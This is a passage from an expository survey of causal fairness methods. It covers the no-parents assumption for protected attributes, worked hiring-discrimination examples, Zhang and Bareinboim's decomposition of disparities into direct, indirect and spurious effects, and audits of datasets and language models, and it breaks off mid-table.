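The assumption fits some disabilities better than others. Fawkes and colleagues write that nothing could be said to cause "many disabilities", which may be roughly true of some that people are born with. But a dangerous job can disable a worker and also limit the worker's later job offers, and age can affect both health and hiring.

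Fawkes and colleagues also use disability to show that ignorability can have unfair results. They imagine a condition that halves the time a student can study. Anyone who applies to law school despite the condition is probably exceptional and, without it, would have done better than most other applicants. But under ignorability, if these applicants had not had the condition, they would on average have looked like the applicants who don't have it.

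Silva replies that a counterfactually fair predictor can still recognise exceptional applicants. Suppose two applicants have the same grade, only one is disabled, and the disability never raises anyone's grade. The disabled applicant's grade would have been at least as high without the disability, and the other applicant's grade would have been no higher with it. A predictor that gives positive weight to both each applicant's grade with the disability and their grade without it therefore ranks the disabled applicant at least as high. This only partly answers the complaint, because the model could still underestimate how much better the disabled applicant would have done without the disability.

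Nationality usually depends on where people are born and who their parents are, and both also affect their prospects. Many countries require people to pass a language test before they can change nationality, so knowledge of the language can influence both nationality and hiring.

Whether the assumption is reasonable also depends on what a dataset records as the attribute. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* accepts the no-parents assumption for sex and race in tabular data but rejects it for images, where a sensitive attribute is a visual characteristic that can change and that other attributes can influence. A back-door path may then connect the sensitive attribute to another attribute, G, and a counterfactually fair classifier may still treat groups differently unless it is also insensitive to G.

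### Can sex or race be a separate cause?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, doubt that a protected attribute belongs in a causal diagram as a separate node. Such diagrams assume modularity, meaning that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same. They argue that this is false for social categories, because many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status.

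They use religion as an example. Belief in the resurrection of Christ is part of what Catholicism is, so it would be a mistake to draw it as either a cause or an effect of being Catholic. If the relation were causal and modular, all Catholics could replace Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a temple without changing the meaning of the category "Catholic" or its other effects.

They make the same argument about sex. In their view, part of the social meaning of sex is that more men than women apply to mathematics departments. To show why this matters for discrimination, they imagine an admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes. Rejecting them would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would not be wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes.

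If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, no causal arrow between a category and the features that make it up would be correct, so the no-parents assumption is neither true nor false of those features. But they accept that a category can also have real causes. John may be Catholic because his Catholic parents raised him that way. So their objection does not make the no-parents assumption any more plausible for religion.

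Fawkes and colleagues explain why it is hard to say whether family background is part of race or a separate variable. According to social constructivists, historic differences in resources and opportunities are inseparable from racial categories. A counterfactual change of race should then perhaps change family background too, but it is unclear how to interpret such a counterfactual. If race is instead a trait that exists apart from this history, family background correlates with race but is not caused by it, and ignorability fails.

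Silva rejects a related argument, without attributing it to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. The argument is that no aspect of race can meaningfully be a cause, because race has many components and no single intervention clearly controls them all. Silva calls this an "old favorite zombie" and repeats Shalizi's remark that many statisticians who make such claims have worked for the Educational Testing Service. That organisation has an interest in denying that race and sex can cause SAT scores. The remark is about the statisticians' motives and does not refute their argument.

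A better reply is that researchers can intervene on some aspects of race. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* mentions two examples: the race applicants report on job applications, and experiments that randomly assign a race to fictitious patients and compare how clinicians diagnose or treat them. Random assignment makes the no-parents assumption true by design, but X is then only race as the employer or clinician perceives it.

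Experiments of this kind do not fully resolve the objection of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who think that most interpretations of audit studies make the same mistake as causal diagrams. They argue that when an experimenter tells an employer that a Catholic applicant does not attend Mass, the employer's response still depends on what being Catholic means in society, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a separate trait. They do not claim that such interventions on individuals are impossible.

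### The assumption in work from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers, including *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, avoid the no-parents assumption by using the standard fairness model. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* also uses this model, but still assumes no hidden confounding between its groups of variables. *Testing for Causal Fairness* (2025) explicitly assumes unconfoundedness, by which it means that the attributes under test do not determine the intervention.

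*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (2025) uses the phrase "parent-free sensitive attribute model" for the model after an intervention on X, which differs from the no-parents assumption about the model that produced the observed data.

Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, build the assumption into a neural network. FairPFN makes predictions from a table of data and tries to remove the influence of the protected attribute, without needing a causal diagram from the user. It learned to do this from about 1.5 million synthetic causal models. The training procedure repeats four steps:

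1. Generate a small random neural network to serve as the causal model. Choose X from its input layer, the other attributes from later layers, and the outcome from the output layer.
2. Run the model to produce a biased dataset.
3. Cut all connections that lead out of X, and run the model again to produce fair outcomes.
4. Train FairPFN to predict the fair outcomes from the biased data.

Nothing in the model feeds into its input layer, so X never has a parent in the training data. Robertson and colleagues describe exogeneity as the absence of unobserved confounding, but their procedure also excludes measured causes of X. They say they follow Kusner and colleagues for simplicity, and they acknowledge that Plečko and Bareinboim reject this way of modelling protected attributes.

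On the law school and Adult data, the average effect of the protected attribute on FairPFN's predictions was below 0.01, according to causal graphs that Robertson and colleagues assumed. On synthetic data that violated exogeneity, the assumption that the attribute has no parents, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier. FairPFN does not take a diagram as input, so a user who knows that religion and hiring have a common cause cannot supply that information. Robertson and colleagues suggest relaxing the assumption in future versions, which could then distinguish direct and indirect effects from spurious ones. They consider spurious effects legally admissible.

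## What goes wrong when attribute and outcome share a common cause

In the lawsuit, the firm ignores religion altogether. Suppose instead that it holds religion against applicants, but only slightly. Half of the applicants have high education (Z = 1) and half have low education (Z = 0). Believers (X = 1) are rarer among the highly educated:

P(X = 1 | Z = 1) = 0.2

P(X = 1 | Z = 0) = 0.8

The probability of being hired is

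P(Y = 1 | X, Z) = 0.3 + 0.4Z − 0.1X

so high education adds 40 percentage points and belief subtracts 10. There are no mediators. For 1,000 applicants, the firm's records would on average look like this:

| | Low education | High education | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believers | 80 of 400 hired (20%) | 60 of 100 hired (60%) | 140 of 500 hired (28%) |
| Non-believers | 30 of 100 hired (30%) | 280 of 400 hired (70%) | 310 of 500 hired (62%) |

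The total variation is 0.28 − 0.62 = −0.34. The total effect is calculated by averaging over the education of all applicants. The firm would hire 40% of applicants if everyone were a believer and 50% if nobody were, so the total effect is −0.10. The remaining −0.24 comes from the path X ← Z → Y.

### Taking the whole gap for an effect of religion

An analyst who assumes that religion has no parents will equate the two quantities and report an effect of −0.34, which is 3.4 times the true effect.

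In court, this error would overstate how many people the firm harmed. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, explain that liability for discrimination typically depends on whether a person would have received a different decision but for the protected characteristic (the "but-for" test). If the 500 believers had been non-believers with the same education, the firm would have hired 190 of them instead of 140. Believers therefore lost 50 jobs because of religion, but the mistaken analysis puts the loss at 170. If belief never helps anyone get hired, the chance that a randomly chosen rejected believer lost the job because of religion is 50 in 360, or 14%. The mistaken figure is 47%, which is close to the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts often apply.

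The error can also reverse the sign. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua simulate an employer who hires 28.9% of liberals and 37.3% of conservatives. Socio-economic status is a common cause of political belief and hiring, while community service and address are mediators. The observed gap is −8.4 points, but the total effect of being liberal is +2.7 points. An auditor who stopped at the total effect would still miss something, because the direct effect is −11.7 points and the liberals' community service more than makes up for it. (The equations in the appendix draw political belief and socio-economic status independently, which would leave no common cause and no difference between the gap and the total effect. The published figures must come from some other version.)

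### Drawing the common cause as a mediator

Now suppose the analyst has the education records and learns the diagram from data. If the analyst forbids arrows into religion, education becomes a mediator, as age did in the Adult data. With non-believers as the baseline, the formulas for the direct and indirect effects give:

Direct effect = (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) − 0.62 = −0.10

Indirect effect = (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) − 0.62 = −0.24

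The direct effect is correct. The indirect effect should be zero because religion does not influence education, but the analysis now counts the whole spurious part as an indirect effect.

Whether this leads to a wrong verdict depends on how the analyst classifies Z. If the analyst treats Z as a legitimate influence on hiring, the −0.24 counts as explained and is not held against the firm. If the analyst treats Z as a redlining attribute, the analysis will report indirect discrimination at almost five times the 0.05 threshold. Few people would classify education that way, but Z could also be the neighbourhood where an applicant grew up, which may influence both religion and hiring. If the analyst classified neighbourhood as a redlining attribute, the firm would be held responsible for an effect of religion on neighbourhood that does not exist.

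Binkytė and colleagues found that estimates of discrimination in the COMPAS data depended on the direction of the arrows in the causal diagram. Race was the sensitive attribute and violent reoffending within two years was the outcome. When they drew age and sex as effects of race, the total effect was 0.125, equal to the observed gap. When they drew both as causes of race, it was 0.050. They treat age and sex as redlining attributes, and in one of their diagrams the indirect discrimination against non-white defendants was 0.096. Reversing only the arrow between race and age, whose direction the algorithm had left open, changed this to −0.064. With a threshold of 0.05 in both directions, that reversal changes the conclusion from discrimination against non-white defendants to discrimination against white ones.

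Other mistakes in a diagram can be just as harmful. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) had a language model draw diagrams for Alzheimer's disease. In 12 of 15 runs, the resulting conclusion about sex and cognitive test scores differed from the one drawn from the reference diagram.

Evidence of direct discrimination is more robust. *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination* (Maasch, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for it. Like the test in *Achieving non-discrimination in data release*, it compares people who have the same values of the outcome's other parents. The new test finds these parents from the data, which must include all of them. In the hiring example, believers are 10 points behind at each level of education, whichever way the arrow points.

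The choice of diagram affects the size of the direct effect more than its existence. Here both diagrams give the same size only because the penalty is 10 points at both levels of education. In the teacher example of Makhlouf and colleagues, a weak class raises the risk of being fired by 18.25 points in rich neighbourhoods but lowers it by 1 point in poor ones. The average effect over all schools is 8.6 points. If one draws the neighbourhood as a mediator, the direct effect is averaged over the neighbourhoods of the baseline group only. It is then 14.4 points if the baseline is strong classes and 2.9 points if it is weak classes.

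Formulas that subtract P(y | x0) can still give the wrong answer when the diagram correctly includes the arrow Z → X. In the hiring example, they would give a direct effect of 0.40 − 0.62 = −0.22. Even a firm that gave no weight to religion would get 0.50 − 0.62 = −0.12, and so fail the test for direct discrimination.

### What a repair does with the mistaken diagram

The repair in *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* changes hiring rates as little as possible until both effects are at most 0.05. Suppose the analyst has drawn Z as a mediator and marked it as redlining. The indirect effect for believers is then 0.6 times the difference that high education makes to their hiring rate, since 80% of non-believers but only 20% of believers are highly educated. To get from 0.24 to 0.05, the algorithm has to shrink that difference from 40 points to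 about 8. Solving the minimisation for this example gives:

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Believers, low education | 20% | 23% |
| Believers, high education | 60% | 31% |
| Non-believers, low education | 30% | 19% |
| Non-believers, high education | 70% | 70% |
| All believers | 28% | 24% |
| All non-believers | 62% | 60% |

The repaired data pass both tests, yet believers are worse off and the gap has grown from 34 to 35 points. The algorithm mostly lowers the hiring rate of highly educated believers because they are a small group, and changes to small groups add little to the distance it minimises.

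The repair causes part of the problem, since the same thing would happen if education really were a mediator. But with the correct diagram, there would be no indirect effect to remove. The algorithm would only have to reduce the 10-point penalty for believers to 5 points, and could leave the reward for education nearly unchanged.

### Leaving the common cause out of the data

If the firm kept no record of education, the analyst has data only on religion and hiring. With no recorded variable between the two, the entire −0.34 looks like a direct effect. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) describes it as a long-known problem in estimating the effects of race or gender.

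This is worse for the firm than a diagram that shows education as a mediator. An employer can sometimes justify an indirect effect, but Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua hold that a direct effect "can never be justified". The firm's best defence would be to find out how educated its past applicants were. Without those records, it can at most estimate a range for the effect.

A repair that brought the apparent direct effect down to 0.05 would overcorrect. It would raise the hiring rate of believers from 28% to 42.5% and lower that of non-believers from 62% to 47.5%. If the firm applied these changes equally at both levels of education, believers would go from 10 points behind equally educated non-believers to 19 points ahead.

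Someone might want such a preference for believers as affirmative action. It would satisfy Zhang and Bareinboim's definition of "narrowly tailored" affirmative action, which allows a direct preference for the disadvantaged group as long as it is no larger than the disparity that remains once direct discrimination is gone. Here that disparity is 24 points. But a firm should adopt such a policy deliberately, and the analyst in this case believes the repair has only removed the firm's bias.

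Training a classifier without Z can also turn a spurious disparity into real discrimination. A model that predicts hiring from religion alone will learn rates of 28% and 62%. If the firm then follows its predictions, religion will itself change an applicant's chance of being hired by 34 points. One predictor that Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua test seems to behave this way. According to the appendix, it uses only political belief and address. The total effect of being liberal on its predictions is −8.4 points, the same as the observed gap in the training data, although the effect on the original decisions was slightly positive.

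### When a common cause hides discrimination

So far the common cause has made the firm look worse than it is, but it can also do the reverse. Suppose that believers are the better-educated group, with P(X = 1 | Z = 1) = 0.8 and P(X = 1 | Z = 0) = 0.2, and that the penalty for belief is 24 points instead of 10:

| | Low education | High education | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believers | 6 of 100 hired (6%) | 184 of 400 hired (46%) | 190 of 500 hired (38%) |
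| Non-believers | 120 of 400 hired (30%) | 70 of 100 hired (70%) | 190 of 500 hired (38%) |

The total variation is zero because the believers' better education contributes +0.24, which offsets the −0.24 effect of religion. If the 500 believers had been non-believers, the firm would have hired 310 of them, so their religion reduced the number hired by 120, more than twice the reduction in the first example.

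An auditor without education records finds no disparity, and a repair algorithm leaves the data unchanged. A rejected believer who sues has no disparity to show the court. The no-parents assumption makes this worse because it implies that a gap of zero is a total effect of zero, so the auditor may conclude that religion makes no difference on balance. In the teacher example, equal firing rates likewise conceal a large effect.

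Recording education helps even if the analyst draws the arrow the wrong way. With education as a mediator, the direct effect is still the correct −0.24, and the spurious part appears as an indirect effect of +0.24. The analyst will detect the direct discrimination against believers, but if education counts as a redlining attribute, the analyst will also report indirect discrimination against non-believers that does not exist.

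Direct and indirect effects can cancel each other even without a common cause. In a second simulation by Zhang and Bareinboim, the observed disparity is only 0.009 and the spurious effect is equally small, but the direct and indirect effects are each about −0.8. In this model, any change in X also changes the mediator, which exactly cancels X's direct influence on the outcome. The total effect is −0.006, so revealing the problem requires separating the direct path from the indirect one, not just correcting for common causes.

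### A total disparity without any causal effect

Zhang and Bareinboim's simulation of the lawsuit is the opposite extreme. All believers have low education and all non-believers have high education, so the firm, which hires by education alone, takes every non-believer and no believer. Zhang and Bareinboim drew 5,000 samples from this model and computed ten measures. The table combines their results with their overview of which kinds of path each measure can detect:

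| Measure | What it compares | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | The two groups as observed | Yes | Yes | Yes | −1 |
| Total effect | Everyone set to x1, everyone set to x0 | Yes | Yes | No | −0.014 |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | Group x0 had they been x1, group x0 as observed | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| Natural indirect effect | Mediators as under x1 or x0, with X otherwise at x0 | No | Yes | No | 0.02 |
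| Natural direct effect | X at x1 or x0, with mediators as under x0 | Yes | No | No | 0.015 |
| Controlled direct effect | X at x1 or x0, with all other variables fixed | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| Quantitative input influence | Actual outcomes, outcomes with X redrawn at random | Yes | No | No | −0.33 |
| Counterfactual direct effect | Like the natural direct effect, within one group | Yes | No | No | 0 |
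| Counterfactual indirect effect | Like the natural indirect effect, within one group | No | Yes | No | 0 |
| Counterfactual spurious effect | Group x1 had they been x0, group x0 as observed | No | No | Yes | −1 |

Zhang and Bareinboim introduced the last three measures to split the disparity into its parts. Of the seven older measures, only total variation responds to the spurious path, and it does not separate that path from the other two. An expert witness who relied on the remaining six would have to tell the court that religion had no effect, and could not explain why the firm had hired no believers.

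Two of the printed numbers need correcting. The text gives the disparity as 1, but with believers as x1 it is −1, as in the simulation results. The text also calls all the older measures of causal effects "statistically zero", but one of them is printed as −0.33. Zhang and Bareinboim prove elsewhere in the report that this measure is zero if X has no direct effect and the data include all parents of Y. Both conditions hold here, so the −0.33 is presumably an error.

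A "yes" in the table means that a path of this kind can make the measure differ from zero, though it may not, as in the masking example, where the total variation is zero.

The simulation has a more serious problem as a model for a real court case. All believers have low education and all non-believers have high education, so a firm that ignored education and rejected believers would produce the same records as the simulated firm. No measure could distinguish the two firms from the records alone. To conclude that the direct effect is zero, one must already know the firm's rule or assume something about highly educated believers, who do not appear in the records.

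Statisticians call the missing condition positivity. It requires every combination of the attribute and the common cause to have some chance of occurring. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua discuss a case like this, in which a certain level of education always goes with liberal beliefs. They expect such a gap to be an accident of the sample and note that statistical methods exist for it. Those methods still need assumptions about the missing people. In this section's first example, by contrast, a court could compare 100 highly educated believers with 400 highly educated non-believers and find the 10-point penalty.

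## Measuring the spurious effect separately

The no-parents method has no term for the part of a gap that comes from common causes. Zhang and Bareinboim add one, using a counterfactual comparison. In the lawsuit, one would estimate what share of the believers the firm would have hired if they had been non-believers, and compare it with the share of actual non-believers it hired. Religion cannot explain a difference between these rates, because it is the same in both.

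### Three counterfactual effects

Let x1 again stand for believers, x0 for non-believers and y for being hired. The mediator W is where an applicant lives, and W_x0 is where the applicant would live as a non-believer. Y_{x1,W_x0} is the decision the firm would make if it regarded the applicant as a believer, but the applicant lived where they would have as a non-believer.

The counterfactual direct effect of a change from x0 to x1, among the members of group x, is

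DE_{x0,x1}(y | x) = P(Y_{x1,W_x0} = y | x) − P(Y_x0 = y | x)

This is how much the group's hiring rate would change if the firm regarded the group's members as believers instead of non-believers, but they had the addresses they would have as non-believers.

The counterfactual indirect effect changes the addresses instead:

IE_{x0,x1}(y | x) = P(Y_{x0,W_x1} = y | x) − P(Y_x0 = y | x)

Here the firm regards everyone in the group as a non-believer throughout, but they live where they would have lived as believers.

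The counterfactual spurious effect compares the two groups with X at x0 for both:

SE_{x0,x1}(y) = P(Y_x0 = y | x1) − P(y | x0)

Zhang and Bareinboim prove that each effect is zero if the diagram has no path of the corresponding kind. If the diagram is right, a nonzero direct effect therefore shows that the firm uses religion, and a nonzero spurious effect shows that a back-door path exists.

### The causal explanation formula

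To split the total variation, one adds and subtracts the rate at which the firm would have hired the believers had they been non-believers:

TV = [P(Y_x0 = y | x1) − P(y | x0)] + [P(y | x1) − P(Y_x0 = y | x1)]

The first bracket is the spurious effect. The second concerns believers only, and is the negative of what statisticians call the effect of treatment on the treated:

ETT_{x1,x0}(y) = P(Y_x0 = y | x1) − P(y | x1)

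This is how much the believers' hiring rate would rise had they been non-believers. So

TV = SE_{x0,x1}(y) − ETT_{x1,x0}(y)

The next step adds and subtracts P(Y_{x0,W_x1} = y | x1), the rate at which the firm would hire believers if it took them for non-believers but they kept their own addresses:

ETT_{x1,x0}(y) = [P(Y_{x0,W_x1} = y | x1) − P(y | x1)] − [P(Y_{x0,W_x1} = y | x1) − P(Y_x0 = y | x1)]

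= DE_{x1,x0}(y | x1) − IE_{x0,x1}(y | x1)

Substituting this gives what Zhang and Bareinboim call the causal explanation formula:

TV = SE_{x0,x1}(y) + IE_{x0,x1}(y | x1) − DE_{x1,x0}(y | x1)

It holds for any structural functions and any distribution of the background variables, because the derivation only adds and subtracts the same terms.

The direct effect has a minus sign because it describes the reverse change, from believer to non-believer. If believers would gain 10 points once the firm stopped penalising them, the penalty contributes −10 points to the gap.

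One cannot replace −DE_{x1,x0} with DE_{x0,x1}, because the two hold the address at different values. Suppose a firm hires 30% of believers who live near a religious institution and 60% of all other applicants. All believers live near one, no non-believer does, and there is no common cause. The gap is −30 points. DE_{x0,x1} is zero because a believer with a non-believer's address faces no penalty, and IE_{x0,x1} is zero because a non-believer with a believer's address faces none either. The reverse direct effect, DE_{x1,x0}, is +30 points, so subtracting it gives the correct total.

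Zhang and Bareinboim also derive a version that uses the opposite changes:

TV = DE_{x0,x1}(y | x0) − SE_{x1,x0}(y) − IE_{x1,x0}(y | x0)

In the same example, this version attributes all 30 points to the indirect path. Neither version is wrong, since the penalty requires both the religion and the address, but an auditor who reports only one could mislead readers.

The size of the spurious part can also depend on the version. In the teacher example of Makhlouf and colleagues, where firing rates are equal overall, suppose x1 denotes weak classes and x0 strong ones. The spurious part is then −2.9 points in the first version and −14.4 in the second. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* instead defines the spurious effect as total variation minus total effect, which gives −8.6. The three figures differ because the neighbourhood affects firing much more for teachers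 with weak classes than for those with strong ones.

### Computing the effects from records

Every probability in the formula has the form P(Y_{i,W_j} = y | k). Here i is the religion the firm sees, j the religion that determines the address, and k the group the person really belongs to. If the records contain Z and W, and hidden causes do not interfere, then

P(Y_{i,W_j} = y | k) = Σ_{z,w} P(y | i, w, z) · P(w | j, z) · P(z | k)

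Changing religion does not change education, so Z keeps the distribution it has in group k. Among people with the same education, believers and non-believers do not differ in the background factors that affect address and hiring. The addresses of group j therefore show where members of group k would have lived under X = j, and the hiring decisions for group i show how the firm would have treated them under X = i. This again assumes ignorability, but only among people with the same Z, which is weaker than assuming it in the whole population.

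Write R(i, j, k) for the sum in the formula above. Each effect is then the difference between two such sums:

DE_{x0,x1}(y | x) = R(x1, x0, x) − R(x0, x0, x)

IE_{x0,x1}(y | x) = R(x0, x1, x) − R(x0, x0, x)

SE_{x0,x1}(y) = R(x0, x0, x1) − R(x0, x0, x0)

Each effect changes only one of the three positions. The spurious effect changes the last, so we calculate it by weighting the non-believers' hiring rate at each level of education by each group's distribution of education in turn. Swapping x0 and x1 in the first line gives the reverse direct effect used in the explanation formula.

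The firm with 1,000 applicants hired 28% of believers and 62% of non-believers, a gap of −0.34. Among non-believers, it hired 30% of those with low education and 70% of those with high education. Low education is 60 points more common among believers, and high education 60 points less common, so

SE_{x0,x1}(y) = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × (−0.6) = −0.24

There are no mediators, so the indirect effect is zero. The reverse direct effect is the gain believers would make if the firm treated them like equally educated non-believers:

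DE_{x1,x0}(y | x1) = (0.3 − 0.2) × 0.8 + (0.7 − 0.6) × 0.2 = 0.10

The formula then gives −0.24 + 0 − 0.10 = −0.34. About 70% of the gap comes from education and the rest from the firm's use of religion. In the example where better-educated believers faced a larger penalty, the same calculation gives +0.24 − 0.24 = 0, so it detects discrimination even though the hiring rates are equal.

In a linear model, the calculation reduces to multiplying regression coefficients. Suppose that

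W = aX + bZ + noise

Y = cX + dZ + eW + noise

and let s be the slope from a regression of Z on X, that is, the average difference in Z that goes with a one-unit difference in X. For a one-unit change in X:

- the direct effect is c;
- the indirect effect is a·e;
- the spurious effect is s·(d + b·e).

The product b·e appears because Z can also affect the outcome through the mediator, along X ← Z → W → Y. In a linear model, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so the minus sign disappears and the total variation is the sum of the three effects. The hiring example has this form, with s = −0.6, d = 0.4 and c = −0.1.

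### A nonlinear simulation

Zhang and Bareinboim also apply the formula to a logistic model in which all three kinds of path contribute. The probability of a favourable outcome is L(t + 0.5x + 0.5z + 0.5w), where L(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s) and t is a decision threshold. They calculate the effects directly from the equations and find a total disparity of 0.3520 at t = 0.

One can reproduce the result by moving from group x0 to group x1 one path at a time. The published figures fit a difference of 2 in Z between the groups, and the mediator differs by 0.5:

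| Change | Score | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group x0 as observed | 0 | 0.5000 | |
| Z changes to its value in group x1 | 1 | 0.7311 | Spurious: 0.2311 |
| W changes as well | 1.25 | 0.7773 | Indirect: 0.0462 |
| X changes on the direct path as well | 1.75 | 0.8520 | Direct: 0.0747 |

The printed sum swaps the first two contributions, giving 0.0462 as the spurious effect and 0.2311 as the indirect effect. The paper's figures for policies that remove one path confirm the order in the table. The remaining disparity is 0.2773 without the direct path, 0.3057 without the indirect path and 0.1209 without the spurious path. Removing the spurious path reduces the disparity most at every threshold in the paper, from −2 to 2.

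They obtain these policy figures by subtracting one contribution from the total. In a nonlinear model, the result is not always the gap that a real policy would leave. If a policy removed the indirect path by giving everyone the mediator value of group x0, the gap would be 0.3176. With the value of group x1, it would be 0.2898, and the subtraction gives neither figure. The ranking of the three policies still holds at t = 0, but the exact figures do not.

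### When there is no back-door path

If no back-door path connects X and Y, believers and non-believers would have the same hiring rate under X = x0:

P(Y_x0 = y | x1) = P(Y_x0 = y | x0) = P(y | x0)

The spurious effect is therefore zero. The direct and indirect effects no longer depend on which group one considers, and they become Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects. With no Z in the model, their formulas are

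NDE = Σ_w [P(y | x1, w) − P(y | x0, w)] · P(w | x0)

NIE = Σ_w P(y | x0, w) · [P(w | x1) − P(w | x0)]

These are the ordinary mediation formulas, which researchers in many fields use to divide a total effect. The first formula gives the direct effect that Zhang, Wu and Wu calculate for the bank, with zip code and income as W. Their indirect effect is part of the second, because it includes only the paths through redlining attributes. The no-parents method is thus a special case of the new analysis, for data in which the spurious effect is zero.

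If the sensitive attribute X has parents, the new formulas also correct the estimate of the direct effect, which is −0.22 in the hiring example under the no-parents formulas. The counterfactual direct effect uses the same distribution of education in both terms, so it is zero for a firm that ignores religion.

A spurious effect of zero does not prove that no back-door path exists, partly because the effects of common causes can cancel out. If education contributes −0.24 to the gap, age might contribute +0.24 because believers are also older and the firm prefers older people.

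A back-door path can also affect the outcome only when X is x1, in which case SE_{x0,x1} misses it. Suppose the firm hires 60% of non-believers whatever their education, but 20% of believers with low education and 60% of those with high education. If everyone were a non-believer, the actual believers and the actual non-believers would be hired at the same rate, so SE_{x0,x1} is zero. If everyone were instead a believer, the hiring rate would be 24 percentage points higher for the actual non-believers than for the actual believers because of their education.

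Zhang and Bareinboim's second simulation, in which the direct and indirect effects offset each other, is another example. A hidden cause influences religion, education, address and hiring. Education always has the same value as this hidden cause, and the two cancel exactly in the equations for address and hiring. The true spurious effect is therefore zero despite several back-door paths, and the estimate of 0.009 is sampling noise.

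Plečko and Bareinboim call a measure "admissible" for a mechanism if it is zero whenever the mechanism is absent. This definition also allows the measure to be zero when the mechanism is present. So when *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* calls a relation with zero spurious effect "purely causal", this is true only of the net figure.

### Grouping variables in the standard fairness model

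To use the formulas, an analyst has to decide which variables belong to Z and which to W. In the standard fairness model of Plečko and Bareinboim, variables that X does not influence go into Z, and those it might influence go into W. Either group can be empty. In the Berkeley admissions example, Z is empty and W is the choice of department.

As Plečko and Bareinboim prove, this grouping is enough for calculating the effects, whatever the arrows within each group.

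The formulas also apply whether Z causes X or is merely associated with it. For example, education might make people less religious, or a strict upbringing might make them more religious and also shorten their schooling. In both cases, the groups differ in education, and changing someone's religion would not change their education. The formulas use only these two facts, so Zhang and Bareinboim treat Z → X and a double-headed arrow between Z and X as equally valid. The model excludes an arrow from X to Z.

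That double-headed arrow is the only hidden common cause the basic model allows between groups. No hidden cause may link X to W or Y, Z to W or Y, or W to Y. The strict upbringing is harmless if it affects hiring only through religion and education. If it also gives applicants useful family connections, it links religion directly to hiring, and the formulas no longer hold. (Researchers can then sometimes calculate a range for each effect, the approach of *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*.)

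An analyst cannot use the data to check whether the grouping is right. Zhang and Bareinboim point out that the model implies no independence between variables, so it fits any data on X, Z, W and Y. Analysts have to rely on knowledge of the setting, and they disagree. Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code among their examples of Z, whereas Zhang, Wu and Wu treat it as a mediator through which race affects loans. Both choices can be reasonable, since a zip code may be where someone grew up or where they chose to live as an adult.

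### Audits of datasets

Plečko and Bareinboim provide software, the R package faircause, that estimates the three effects. Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis*, used it to study race in the Adult data and in about 467,000 home loan records from Washington State. The outcomes are earning more than $50,000 and getting a loan. With signs arranged so that the parts add up to the total, apart from rounding, they found:

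| Comparison | Total variation | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, white minus non-white | 0.104 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.057 |
| Loans, white minus non-white | 0.041 | 0.055 | −0.005 | −0.009 |
| Loans, non-Asian minus Asian | 0.005 | 0.030 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

In the last row, Asian and other applicants get loans at almost the same rate, even though there is a direct effect of 3 points against Asian applicants. This direct effect may not be the lender's response to race. The analysis has no variable for credit history, so any effect of race through credit history would count as direct. The spurious effects are also uncertain. For the loans, Z includes the type of property and the type of loan, and for income it includes marital status. If race influences any of these, part of the spurious effect is really indirect.

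*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* presents FAIRMIND, a tool that automates more of such audits. The user names the outcome, the protected attribute, the mediators and the common causes. FAIRMIND then calculates the effects, and a language model writes a report from the results.

One of its examples shows how much the result depends on how the user groups the variables. For sex and income in the Adult data, the researchers treat native country and "relationship" as common causes, and working hours and occupation as mediators. The spurious effect accounts for 0.1683 of the 0.1736 total variation, or 97%, and they conclude that there is no substantial discrimination.

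But "relationship" records a person's position in the household, such as husband or wife. It depends on sex, so the standard fairness model would treat it as a mediator (W). Zhang, Wu and Wu treated marital status, a closely related variable, as a redlining mediator in the Adult data and reported 17.5 points of indirect discrimination against women. The two analyses attribute gaps of nearly the same size to opposite kinds of path and reach opposite verdicts.

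There is also a statistical problem, because the analysis compares men and women within each type of relationship and there are hardly any female husbands or male wives. FAIRMIND fills such gaps by adding an imaginary record for every possible value, which probably affects the result. The language model is unlikely to detect either problem, since its instructions restrict it to the variables and figures it receives. The researchers suggest that future versions could learn from the data which variables are mediators and which are common causes.

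### Audits of language models

The same decomposition can show where disparities in generated text come from. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) compares ten open-weight language models with three American surveys. In one test, a model receives a person's race, sex and age from a survey and writes a story that mentions the person's education and income, and whether they smoke marijuana every month. Another model extracts these details from the story. Race is X, sex and age are Z, education and income are W, and marijuana use is Y. One mechanism produces X and Z together, so the analysis doesn't have to assume a causal direction between race and age.

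Plečko reports these contributions to the difference between minority (African-American or Hispanic) and white people, in percentage points:

| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −3.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Stories by Gemma 3 27B | 4.3 | −0.4 | 6.7 |

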